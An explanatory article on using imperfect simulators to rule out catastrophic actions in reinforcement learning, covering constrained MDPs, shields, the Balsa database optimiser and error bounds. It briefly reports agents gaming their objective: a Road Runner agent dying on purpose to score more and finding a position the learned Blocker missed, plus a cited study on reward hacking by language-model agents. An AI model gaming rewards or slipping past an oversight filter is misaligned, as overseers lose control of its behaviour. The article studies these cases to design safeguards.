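# Using imperfect simulators to rule out catastrophic actions before acting

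## What is a catastrophic action, and how can a simulator rule it out?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns what to do by acting and observing the results. It suits tasks where nobody can write down the right behaviour in advance but somebody can score the outcome. However, some outcomes are too harmful to learn from by trial and error, such as a surgical robot making a cut that kills the patient.

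One remedy is to have the agent consult a simulator before it acts. Here, a simulator is any model that predicts what an action would lead to without anyone taking it. Examples include a physics engine that computes the motion of a robot's joints and the one-line formula a database program uses to estimate the resources a query will need. All such models are wrong somewhere, and engineers call the difference between their predictions and reality the sim-to-real gap. The question is whether a wrong model can still keep an agent away from the worst choices.

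### A robot beside a staircase

Suppose a robot carries parcels across an upstairs landing with a staircase leading down from one side. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which consists of the square of floor it occupies, its speed, and its direction. It takes an *action*, such as rolling one square forward, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, because the floor may be slippery. It also receives a number called the *reward*, say 10 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

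Designers usually want rewards sooner rather than later, so they multiply each reward by a *discount factor* for every step that passes before it arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a delivery after four steps along the edge of the stairs is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. A delivery by the far wall takes eight steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3. The value of a policy is its average total discounted reward. The states, actions, chances and rewards together form a Markov decision process, as long as the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

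Suppose the edge route now carries a 1-in-100 risk of a fall down the stairs. Its value drops to about 6.5, still well above 4.3, so a robot that maximises reward takes it. If the designer deducts 100 points for a fall, the value drops to about 5.5 and the robot still takes the edge route. A deduction of 500 is enough to make the robot avoid it. The robot's safety then depends on the designer's guess about how to weigh falls against parcels.

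A *constrained* Markov decision process removes the exchange rate by keeping two accounts. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most common version, which builds on work by Altman from 1999. Alongside the reward, each action in each state has a safety cost, and the task is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ,

where V_r(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, V_c(π) is its expected discounted safety cost, and ξ is a limit that the designer sets. *ActSafe* (2024) illustrates the division with a robot that earns reward for closeness to its target and incurs a cost of 1 for every collision. On the landing, a fall costs 1. With a limit of one fall per thousand trips the edge route is out, however many parcels it would deliver.

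The limit applies to an average, though, so individual runs can exceed it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the run. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy always goes left five times and then right. If only the *expected* damage must not exceed 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Its average damage is exactly 5, but we can calculate that about a third of its runs exceed 5 and about 13 per cent exceed 10. Wachi and colleagues list stricter formulations for this reason, including one in which the damage must stay within the limit at every step with probability 1. That version comes closest to what people mean by "never", but it is much harder to certify for a machine in a world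 that nobody knows exactly.

### Worse than sub-optimal

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, define a *catastrophic action* as one that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A *sub-optimal* action is merely worse than another that was available. Taking the slower far-wall route is sub-optimal, while rolling off the top step is catastrophic. In the paper's example, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may not hit a pedestrian even once. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction by severity, describing catastrophic actions as orders of magnitude worse than other mistakes.

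*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead defines "catastrophe" as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing. The two definitions mostly cover the same events, but a workshop can repair a robot dented in a fall, and its owner may still regard the fall as unacceptable. Here, "catastrophic" means unacceptable even once, as it does for Saunders and colleagues.

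Whether an action is catastrophic depends on the state in which it is taken. A robot can safely roll forward in the middle of a landing, but doing so at the top step would be disastrous. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, therefore define catastrophe as a property of state-action pairs. They also note that the catastrophic action may come well before the visible harm. In their example, a chain of states leads to an unsafe one, and every action available within the chain moves the agent further along it, so the mistake is entering the chain. Abel and colleagues give a physical example, in which a car with a lot of momentum cannot brake at the last second as a slow car can. A check that covers only one step ahead would allow a robot to speed towards the stairs until its brakes could no longer help.

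### Why trial and error meets the catastrophe first

Saunders and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone cannot deliver zero catastrophes. Their argument concerns *model-free* agents, which learn directly how well actions turn out, without building a model of the world. Such an agent lowers its estimate of an action after a bad experience with that action or a similar one. Before the first such experience, it has no evidence that the action is bad. The argument assumes that the agent starts without prior knowledge.

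*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) placed a simulated robot on a small island, where it would break if it entered the water. The agent received its distance from the nearest water as a separate safety signal. Two deep-learning agents that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C, each trained for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm had any way to use the safety signal, so it had no effect on them.

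An agent can keep taking a catastrophic action even after being heavily penalized for it. Saunders and colleagues tested this with the video game Pong. They defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe and set a penalty larger than any score the agent could earn in a game. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time but never stopped entering it completely. When they inspected an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. They attributed this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network that keeps training on new experience loses lessons that the new experience no longer contains.

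These results are for 2017 agents that began with no knowledge. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the same tasks to four language models. The prompts described neither the goal nor the hazards, and the models had no training on the tasks. On the island, all four averaged between 43.7 and 46 points, where the estimated maximum is about 45. The models may have already learned about such hazards from text, though Çağatan and Zhao did not test this. That would be consistent with the argument of Saunders and colleagues, which is about agents that start without prior knowledge. But the models' knowledge was patchy. In a task where the agent must get past a lake of lava whose boundary has shifted, three of the models averaged below −30 and the best about −6.5, against a maximum of roughly 40. In one episode, a model wrongly reasoned that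 it was in line with the safe gap and moved up while directly beneath a lava tile.

Theoretical results agree with the early experiments. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume *ergodicity*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, observe that such a world holds no real danger, because every mistake is recoverable. They drop the assumption and consider an agent that explores enough to become optimal eventually in every computable environment. They prove that, unless near-maximal reward is available for ever, this agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation. A parcel robot doesn't need to master every computable environment, but it faces the same underlying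 difficulty. As Plaut and colleagues put it, an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot predict which untried action leads to disaster. It has to get that information from another source, such as a mentor it can ask, as in their work, or a simulator.

### Learning about danger in simulation

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, gave an influential account of this idea. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods cannot tell these experiments apart because they pick actions at random or treat whatever is unexplored as promising. Programmers can write rules to prevent particular disasters, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei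 and colleagues thought this could work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but that it was unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid.

Among several alternatives, they proposed "simulated exploration", in which the agent would learn about danger in simulation and then follow a more conservative policy in the real world. This caution is meant to guard against dangers the simulation misses. They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. The proposal is one paragraph long and includes no algorithm or experiment.

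A year later, Saunders and colleagues were less hopeful. They wrote that nobody could simulate people accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. They saw more promise in agents that learn their own simulator, called a *world model*, from safe regions of the world and use it to predict the dangerous ones, much as chemists avoid some substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

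A simulator can help rule out catastrophic actions at three points. The earliest is *training before any real action*. Abel and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the agent acts in the simulator while a human watches, then moves to the real environment when the human judges it ready. The robot can fall down simulated stairs ten thousand times without damage, using only computing time. After the switch, the agent no longer uses the simulator. What it learned there about stairs, including anything the simulator got wrong, remains only in its policy.

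*Checking a single action just before it is taken* uses the simulator while the agent is running. The agent proposes an action, the simulator predicts the outcome, and a filter blocks the action if the outcome looks catastrophic. Researchers call such a filter a *shield*. Shperberg and colleagues write it as a function that gives 1 for a safe state-action pair and 0 for an unsafe one. The agent's probabilities for unsafe actions drop to zero, and the rest scale up in proportion so that they sum to 1. For example, the robot might roll forward with probability 0.5, left with 0.3 and back with 0.2. If the shield rejects forward, the robot rolls left with probability 0.6 and back with 0.4. If the shield rejects every action, a default policy takes over. Shperberg and colleagues describe one shield, by Giacobbe and colleagues (2021), that runs a software emulator of the environment forward a fixed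 number of steps from each candidate action. This can catch the speeding robot if the emulator runs enough steps for the robot to reach the stairs.

The last opportunity is *screening a finished policy before deployment*. Shperberg and colleagues propose validating every new policy against a stored list of state-action pairs that have already proved catastrophic. A simulator can extend this screening to dangers nobody has met yet, by running the policy through many simulated trips and counting the falls. Even if the simulator is perfect, a thousand trips without a fall are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of about three falls per thousand.

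### Missed dangers and false alarms

A simulator used in any of these ways can make two kinds of error. A *missed danger* is a dangerous action that the simulator passes as safe. For example, if it models the landing as dry carpet when the real floor is polished stone, it may pass the edge route. A *false alarm* is a safe action that the simulator rejects as dangerous, as when it overestimates the braking distance and bars the robot from half the landing.

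Missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm on the edge route adds four steps to each delivery, a loss of performance that the robot can tolerate every day. A missed danger may destroy the robot, and improving the simulator afterwards won't bring it back. Even a small rate of missed dangers adds up quickly. Plaut and colleagues score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because it has to survive all of them. If each step is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of surviving a thousand steps is only about 37 per cent.

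A check could avoid missing any danger by rejecting every action, but a useful one has to let enough through for the task to get done. Saunders and colleagues handled this with an adjustable threshold. A human watched an agent play a game for four and a half hours and blocked its catastrophic moves. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate those decisions and scored how dangerous each proposed action looked. The researchers recommend starting with a very low threshold, so that the Blocker stops anything faintly suspicious, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the game. A lower threshold gives a wider margin against missed dangers but causes more false alarms. How wide the margin needs to be depends on how wrong the model can be, and for some settings mathematical bounds connect the two.

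This worked in Pong, where the agent caused no catastrophes and played well. It failed at first in Road Runner, where a bird flees a coyote and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, running to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker missed the danger because the position was too unlike its training examples. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Twenty minutes of correcting mislabelled training frames, followed by retraining, cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

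False alarms also tend to last, because the agent never takes an action that the simulator wrongly rejects and so never gets the real experience that would show the action is safe. The robot may keep taking the long way round the landing for years. A missed danger, by contrast, becomes apparent the first time the agent takes the action.

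## How did a crude cost model keep a database program away from disastrous plans?

In *Balsa*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to decide how a database should carry out its queries. Before running any queries, the program learned from a crude simulator, a one-line formula whose inputs are often wrong by a factor of a hundred. This training steered it away from most of the extremely slow choices, and a time limit kept the rest from running too long.

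### Query plans

A database keeps its data in tables, and a query usually needs facts from several of them. The database combines two tables with a *join*, which pairs each row of one with every matching row of the other. With three or more tables, it has to choose the order in which to join them. Every order gives the same answer, but some take thousands of times longer than others because they build an enormous intermediate result and discard most of it.

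The database also has to choose a method for each join. A *nested-loop join* in its simplest form compares every row of one table with every row of the other. A *hash join* first sorts the rows of one table into labelled bins, so it has to compare each row of the other table with only one bin. The join order, the join methods and the way of reading each table make up a *query plan*, which the *query optimiser* picks.

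A traditional optimiser generates many candidate plans, predicts how much work each would take, and runs the one that should take the least. The formula for this prediction is called a *cost model*, which is unrelated to the safety cost in a constrained Markov decision process. Its main input is an estimate of how many rows each step will produce. Good optimisers take years to build. Developers were still changing the optimiser in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, more than 20 years after the database was released. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could learn to choose plans without copying an existing optimiser.

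In reinforcement learning terms, the state is a partly built plan, an action adds a join to it, and the reward is the negative of the running time. An untrained agent picks plans more or less at random, and most plans are slow. Yang and colleagues point out that a bad query plan keeps the agent waiting, whereas in games such as chess a bad move tends to end the game sooner, so the agent can learn from it quickly.

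Six untrained agents each planned 94 queries from the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 deliberately difficult queries about films. The median agent's plans took 45 times as long to run as PostgreSQL's, and the worst agent's took 79 times as long, or 2.5 hours instead of 2 minutes.

### A formula that counts rows

The simulator in Balsa is a formula called C_out, which dates from 1995:

C_out(T) = |T| if T is a single table

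C_out(T) = |T| + C_out(T₁) + C_out(T₂) if T is the join of T₁ and T₂

Here |T| is the estimated number of rows in T after any filters. The cost of a plan is the total estimated size of all the tables it reads and all the results it produces. The formula leaves out join methods, disk, memory and processor. Yang and colleagues chose it because it contains so little expert knowledge and applies to almost any database.

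Suppose a recruitment site has a table A of 1,000 people, a table B of 100,000 job adverts, and a table C listing the 10 people who asked for email alerts. The people and adverts are spread evenly over 20 cities, so each city has 5,000 adverts. The query returns all adverts in the home city of each person on the alert list. Joining A with B pairs every person with 5,000 adverts, which gives 5,000,000 rows. Joining A with C gives only 10 rows. The final result has 50,000 rows whichever join is done first.

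| | A and C first | A and B first |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in the three tables | 101,010 | 101,010 |
| Rows after the first join | 10 | 5,000,000 |
| Rows in the final result | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| C_out | 151,020 | 5,151,010 |

The bad plan's cost is 34 times the good plan's. Now suppose the database estimates that joining A with C will produce 1,000 rows, a hundred times too many. The good plan's cost rises to 152,010, but the ratio is still about 34.

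An error in the large number matters more. If the database underestimates the join of A with B by a factor of a thousand, it estimates 5,000 rows and the bad plan appears to cost 156,010. That is only 3 per cent more than the good plan, but the order is still right. The two plans differ only in their first join, so their order reverses only if the database estimates fewer rows for A with B than for A with C. With the other estimates correct, that would take an underestimate of more than 500,000-fold. The formula can tolerate very large errors here because the gap between the plans is even larger.

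### From simulated plans to real ones

Balsa trained in its simulator before taking any real action. For each training query, it listed the possible two-table joins, built three-table plans from those with the lowest C_out, and continued to larger plans. It recorded the C_out of every plan it considered, including poor ones. It skipped queries with 12 or more tables because listing their plans takes too long.

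The program also labeled each partial plan with the cost of the finished plan that contained it. A neural network trained on these examples learned to predict what a partial plan would cost once finished, as well as what it costs so far. The finished cost matters because a harmless-looking first join can commit the database to a terrible second one. The simulator produced about 516,000 examples in 7 minutes, and training on them took about another 24 minutes.

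At this point the agents had not run any queries. Their plans took at most 5.8 times as long as PostgreSQL's, compared with up to 79 times for the untrained agents.

The program then learned from actually running its plans. In each round, it planned and ran all the training queries, then used the measured times to correct the network's predictions. Yang and colleagues let every query in the first round run to the end because they assumed the simulator had already taught the program to avoid the worst plans. They then set a time limit of twice the longest running time in that round. If the slowest query took 30 seconds, the program would stop any later query after 60 seconds. When the longest running time fell in a later round, they lowered the limit accordingly. The program recorded each stopped plan as having taken 4,096 seconds, a deliberately large number that steered it away from similar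 plans.

The agent also had to try unfamiliar plans to find better ones. In early experiments it occasionally picked one at random, but random plans often hit the time limit and slowed down learning. Yang and colleagues instead had the agent find ten promising plans for each query and run the best-ranked one it had not yet tried. Once it had run all ten, it went back to the top-ranked plan. This limited its experiments to plans that the network already rated as reasonable.

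Balsa matched PostgreSQL on the training queries after 1.4 hours of real execution. By the end of training, its plans ran 2.1 times as fast as PostgreSQL's on those queries and 1.7 times as fast on 19 queries outside the training set.

### What the simulator contributed

Yang and colleagues tested how much the simulator contributed by replacing it or removing it. The agent caught up with PostgreSQL in about 0.3 hours when it used PostgreSQL's own cost model, which accounts for join methods and many details of how PostgreSQL runs them. It took 1.4 hours with C_out and 3.8 hours with no simulator. The more accurate simulator mainly saved time, since the agents that started from C_out ended up almost as good as those that started from PostgreSQL's model.

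However, the agents without a simulator also finished training, which surprised Yang and colleagues. They credit the time limits and the cautious exploration. So the simulator wasn't necessary to finish training, at least when something else limited the damage from each mistake.

The simulator mattered much more on new queries. Agents trained without it did well on the training queries but were so erratic on unseen ones that Yang and colleagues call this option impractical. They attribute the difference to the wider range of plans the simulator covered. One round of real execution yields only about 700 partial plans, so it would take at least 700 rounds to collect as many examples as the simulator supplied in 7 minutes. The simulated costs were inaccurate, but they covered thousands of plans per query, including many that would be bad to run for real.

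A comparison with an earlier system supports this explanation. *Neo* (2019) was the first program to learn the whole job of a query optimiser, and it started by imitating PostgreSQL's plans. Yang and colleagues built their own version of Neo because the original code was not public. Before any learning from real execution, Balsa's plans ran about five times as fast as that version's. Imitation had given the Neo agent one good plan per query and almost no information about bad ones. Many rough estimates of both good and bad plans were more useful for avoiding disasters than a few expert examples.

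The simulator did not rule out every disastrous plan. When Yang and colleagues switched off the time limits but kept the simulator, the agents occasionally chose extremely slow plans, sometimes after they had already caught up with PostgreSQL. With the limits on, these spikes in running time disappeared and the agents caught up about 35 per cent sooner.

The time limit works because it caps the harm a bad plan can do. If T is the longest running time in the first round, no later query can take more than 2T, and a round of 94 queries run one after another can take no more than 188T. The queries in the benchmark only read data, so stopping one wastes time but leaves the database unchanged. Most of the catastrophes that worry robot designers, such as a robot falling down the stairs, can't be stopped safely partway through.

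Yang and colleagues use "disastrous" to mean extremely slow. During training, such a plan is not catastrophic in the sense of being unacceptable even once. Balsa is good evidence that a crude simulator can make very bad choices much rarer, but not that it can eliminate them. The spikes suggest that Balsa's simulator did not eliminate them.

Yang and colleagues also tested how inaccurate the simulator could be without harming Balsa's plans. It used PostgreSQL's row estimates, which on this benchmark have a median error of about 100-fold and errors of up to a million-fold. They made these estimates worse by dividing them by random numbers with a median of 5, and saw little effect on the plans.

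This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A factor of 5 is small next to errors already around 100. The plans also came after hours of real execution, during which performance improved by a factor of 4 to 40, so the agent had plenty of time to correct the simulator's mistakes. It would be more informative to count the disastrous plans in the first round of real execution, when the agent has learned only from the simulator. Random noise is also a mild kind of error, because it affects good and bad plans alike. An estimator that consistently underestimates the largest results would be more dangerous.

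### Wrong inputs and wrong formulas

Database estimators have this tendency, at least on the film queries. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) created the Join Order Benchmark to find out which part of an optimiser causes slow plans. They ran the queries to get the true number of rows at every step, so they could give PostgreSQL's optimiser either the true numbers or the estimates and compare the plans it chose.

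The choice of cost formula mattered little. With true row counts, PostgreSQL's cost model, which has more than 4,000 lines of code, predicted running times with a median error of 38 per cent. Adjusting its settings for data held in memory reduced the error to 30 per cent. The researchers also tried a very simple formula that, much like C_out, adds up the rows passing through each step, with small corrections for how the database reads tables. Given true row counts, its plans ran 34 per cent faster on average than the standard model's, while the adjusted model's plans ran 41 per cent faster.

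Errors in the row counts were far larger. PostgreSQL's estimate was wrong by a factor of ten or more for 16 per cent of results that involved one join, 32 per cent with two joins and 52 per cent with three. All five databases in the study routinely made errors of a thousandfold or more, and their estimates tended to be too low. Underestimates make the bad plan in the recruitment example look harmless, so they cause missed dangers rather than false alarms.

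Because of these errors, about 5 per cent of the queries took more than 100 times as long with PostgreSQL's estimates as with the true counts. With one commercial database's estimates, 25 per cent did.

Most of the queries that failed to finish in a reasonable time did so because the optimiser had estimated very few rows and therefore chosen a simple nested-loop join. Leis and colleagues note that PostgreSQL would choose this method at a predicted cost of 1,000,000 even if a hash join came to 1,000,001. This tiny predicted saving carries a large risk. If both tables have 100 times as many rows as estimated, the work of the nested-loop join grows 10,000-fold, while that of the hash join grows only about 100-fold.

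The researchers banned this method except where the database had an index, a directory that lets it jump straight to the matching rows. After that, every query finished, and none ran slower than before. They then let the database enlarge its hash tables while a query was running, and fewer than 4 per cent of the queries took more than twice as long as they would have with the true row counts. The row estimates were still just as bad, but Leis and colleagues concluded that they were usually good enough to rule out the disastrous join orders.

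C_out could not have prevented the nested-loop problem, even with perfect row counts, because it assigns the same cost to a nested-loop join and a hash join. Balsa had to learn the difference from real execution. Better data cannot fix an omission like this, so someone has to add the missing factor to the simulator, exclude the risky option by a separate rule, or limit the damage when it occurs.

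A separate rule can also be too strict. When Yang and colleagues disabled nested-loop joins in their PostgreSQL baseline, where the database had many indexes, the benchmark ran 60 per cent slower. Nested-loop joins that use an index are often the best choice in that setting, so a broad ban rules out good plans too.

The reassuring result about join orders comes from a database with few indexes. When Leis and colleagues added more, the optimiser had more fast plans to choose from but also more chances to choose badly, and 40 per cent of the queries ran slower by a factor of two than they would have with true counts. Yang and colleagues used the more heavily indexed setup, so their improvement from 79 to 5.8 came in the harder setting.

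Ten years later, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025), in *Still Asking*, reaffirmed that row estimates matter much more than the cost formula. They quote Guy Lohman, a veteran of query optimisation at IBM, who put cost-model errors at no more than 30 per cent and row-estimate errors at many orders of magnitude. They also report that on a newer benchmark, SQLStorm, optimisers tend to overestimate row counts as the number of joins increases, the opposite of what happens on the film queries. A safety margin designed for underestimates would therefore be the wrong correction on SQLStorm.

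### Independent tests of learned optimisers

Balsa's performance has been hard to reproduce. In *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023) retrained five learned optimisers under the same conditions and found that PostgreSQL beat them in almost all experiments. They varied how closely the test queries resembled the training queries. In what they expected to be the easiest case, where every test query had close relatives in the training set, Balsa was 411 per cent slower than PostgreSQL end to end. With randomly chosen test queries, it came close to PostgreSQL in two of three trials. In one trial with unfamiliar types of query, 15 queries hit the time limit, though some of these may have been in the training set. Training took between 40 and 85 hours, whereas Yang and colleagues had needed fewer than ten even on a single machine.

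The two studies used different settings, and Lehmann and colleagues caution against comparing their figures directly with earlier ones. Still, their results undermine the claim that Balsa reliably outperforms an expert optimiser. The results bear less on the narrower claim that simulation removes the worst plans, because Lehmann and colleagues compared complete systems and did not test the simulation stage separately.

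Lehmann and colleagues do make one argument against the simulation stage. C_out is measured in rows and real execution in seconds, and the two have very different scales and spreads. A network that switches from one to the other must relearn its predictions, and they argue that it loses whatever progress it made in simulation. This would not affect the first round of real execution, when a missed danger is most likely, because the network still has everything it learned from the simulator. The loss also cannot be total, since the agents that started from C_out caught up with PostgreSQL more than two hours before those with no simulator. But later training may well erase some of what the network learned in simulation about dangerous plans. Lehmann and colleagues suggest training the network to predict which of two plans is better instead of predicting a number, since a ranking means the same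 thing in rows and in seconds.

Another way to improve on C_out would be to learn a more accurate cost model from data. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (2025) compared such models with PostgreSQL's traditional one. The learned models predicted costs more accurately, but the traditional model still led to better join orders. A model with a small average error can still rank a terrible plan above a good one, and ruling out disasters depends on that ranking.

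### Preventing slow plans since Balsa

Yang and colleagues assumed that the contents of the database stay the same, but in real databases both the contents and the queries change. *LIMAO* (2025) tested Balsa while switching between sets of queries, and 464 queries ran past a limit of 60 seconds. Adding a modular memory that carries over knowledge from earlier workloads reduced this to 219, so a time limit is still necessary. *RELOAD* (2026) instead retrains the network on selected partial plans from the past. Both methods are meant to reduce catastrophic forgetting, which also affected the Pong agents.

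Other researchers try to state in advance how slow a plan could be. *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (2025) starts with a set of plans with known predicted and actual running times. It measures the gap between the two for each plan and finds a number C that is at least as large as, say, 90 per cent of the gaps. For a new plan with prediction ĉ, the actual time should lie between ĉ − C and ĉ + C with 90 per cent probability. If the prediction is 8 seconds and C is 5 seconds, the plan should take no more than 13 seconds.

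But the remaining 10 per cent have no upper limit and could include the disastrous plans. An optimiser that always picks the plan with the lowest prediction will tend to pick plans whose predictions are too low, so its chosen plans may exceed the bound more than 10 per cent of the time.

A database can also postpone some decisions until the query is running. *LQRS* (2025) does this, replacing the least reliable input to the cost model, the estimated number of rows, with the number the first steps actually produced. In tests on Spark SQL, a system for querying large datasets, it caused fewer slowdowns than Lero, an earlier learned optimiser. Waiting works because the early steps of a query are harmless and show whether the later ones will be slow. To do the same, a robot would need a first step that is as safe and as informative about the rest of the route.

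Companies have mostly kept their existing optimisers. According to *Still Asking*, this is partly because learned methods are expensive to train and behave unpredictably. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) compares adding machine learning to an existing optimiser to fitting a pacemaker, and replacing the optimiser to a heart transplant. It considers the first approach more feasible in most cases, and describes a production system that changes plans in small steps and uses a separate model to catch changes that would slow queries down. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) tests new plans offline, away from users' queries, and uses the default optimiser's plan unless an alternative has proved faster.

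Planning itself can also stall. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, a learned optimiser called LEON needed about 9.6 hours to plan one set of test queries that then ran in 58 seconds. *EXPLAIN Yourself! Finding Query Planner Stalls Across DBMSes* (2026) searched seven database systems for queries that are slow to plan and found some on every system that took more than three minutes to plan. It therefore recommends a time limit for planning as well, with a fast fallback when the planner exceeds it.

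## Why can a wrong simulator still identify the worst actions?

In the recruitment example, the cost formula could be wrong by an enormous factor and still rank the two plans correctly, because the gap between the plans was larger than the error. The same reasoning applies to any simulator that predicts how good each action is. Once we know how far off its predictions can be, we can work out which actions it can rule out.

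### The 2e rule

Suppose a robot at the top of the stairs can roll left, backward or forward, and its simulator gives these actions values of 6, 4 and −40. Suppose each value is within 3 points of the true one. Rolling left is then worth at least 3 and rolling forward at most −37, so forward cannot be the best action. Rolling backward might be worth as much as 7, so the robot can't rule it out, even though its simulated value is lower than left's.

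In general, let e be the largest error in any simulated value. If action a looks more than 2e worse than action b, then

true value of a ≤ simulated value of a + e < simulated value of b − e ≤ true value of b.

Suppose the simulator's estimate of each action's value is off by at most e. If it rates action a more than 2e below action b, then a is worse than b and cannot be the best action. The margin has to be 2e because the simulator may overrate a by e and underrate b by e at the same time.

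This rule ensures that the agent never discards its best action, but safety depends more on discarding the terrible ones. The *value gap* of an action is how much worse it is than the best available action. An action with a true value gap of more than 4e must look more than 2e worse in simulation, so the rule always discards it. In the example, the rule discards every action more than 12 points below the best. An agent that takes the action with the highest simulated value gets a stronger guarantee, since it never takes an action more than 2e below the best, but it may discard the best action.

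### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Engineers rarely know e directly. They are more likely to know how accurately the simulator predicts a single step. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) shows how single-step errors can affect the long-run values.

Rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ, no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The simulator has the same states and actions as reality, but its rewards and transition probabilities may be wrong. No reward is off by more than some number β, and for each state and action, the absolute errors in the probabilities of the possible next states add up to at most the same β. This sum is the *L1 distance*. If the floor really makes the robot slip with probability 0.05 and the simulator uses 0.045, the probability of not slipping is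 also off by 0.005, so the L1 distance is 0.01.

Feng and colleagues prove that the optimal action values in the simulator and in reality then differ by at most

min( 1/(1−γ), β/(1−γ)² ).

An optimal action value is the expected discounted reward from taking an action and acting as well as possible afterwards. The term 1/(1−γ) is just the full range of possible values. To derive the other term, start with a policy that stays the same in both worlds, and let E be the largest error in the value of any action under that policy. The error has three sources:

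- The immediate reward may be off by β.
- The simulator may give too much probability to the wrong next states. The misplaced probability is at most β and the value at stake is at most 1/(1−γ), one step in the future, so this adds at most γβ/(1−γ).
- The simulated value of the next state may itself be off by E, which adds at most γE.

The first two add up to β/(1−γ). So E ≤ β/(1−γ) + γE, and solving for E gives E ≤ β/(1−γ)².

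The best policy may differ between the simulator and reality, but the bound still holds. Reality's best policy loses at most E in value when it runs in the simulator, so the highest simulated value can't be more than E below the highest true value. Swapping the simulator and reality in this argument shows that the gap can't exceed E in the other direction either.

### Learning with the remaining actions

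Feng and colleagues use this bound to save real experience. Their algorithm computes the optimal action values in the simulator and, in each state, deletes every action whose simulated value gap reaches a cut-off of

2 · min( 1/(1−γ), β/(1−γ)² ) − ε(1−γ)/2.

This is 2e minus a small allowance. Here, ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best possible one, and accepting a slightly worse policy lets the algorithm delete slightly more actions. The agent then learns in the real environment as usual, choosing only among the remaining actions.

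Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent needs about N/((1−γ)³ε²) real samples, where N is the total number of remaining actions across all states that offer a choice. Without a simulator, the same formula applies, but N counts every action. If there are 1,000 states with 10 actions each and the simulator leaves 2 in each state, N falls from 10,000 to 2,000 and the agent needs about a fifth as many samples. If only one action remains in every state, the simulator's best policy works in reality unchanged. If all actions are equally good in the simulator, using it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

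They also show that no other algorithm could do much better. They construct a set of possible realities, all within β of the simulator, each with a different leading action that is slightly better than the rest. An agent can only tell these realities apart by trying each of those actions many times. The resulting lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, but N counts only the actions within a narrower cut-off. When the simulator shows a clear gap between the good actions and the bad ones, both cut-offs leave the same actions and the two bounds are nearly equal.

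The simulator is much less useful for choosing among the good actions. Feng and colleagues tested this on a sailing problem with a simulator that was within 0.3 of reality. A learner that began with the simulated values had a head start over one that began with nothing, but it needed just as many real samples to reach the highest rewards.

The theorem concerns the number of samples the agent needs and doesn't account for harm done while collecting them. It assumes that the agent can try any remaining action in any state as often as it likes, so the agent may try a dangerous action thousands of times if the cut-off doesn't remove it. The agent must also know β in advance, and β has to cover the simulator's worst error anywhere, because even one wrong state-action pair can make a simulator useless, as Feng and colleagues note, citing Jiang.

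### How the horizon affects the margin

The quantity 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It is squared in the bound because the simulator can make an error at every step, and each error can affect all the reward that follows.

With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, about 10 steps matter, values run from 0 to 10, and the error is at most 1, so the simulator can exclude actions that look about 2 points worse than the best. If γ rises to 0.99 while β, and so the simulator's accuracy at each step, stays the same, about 100 steps matter and values run from 0 to 100. The error bound is then also 100, which is too large to exclude any action.

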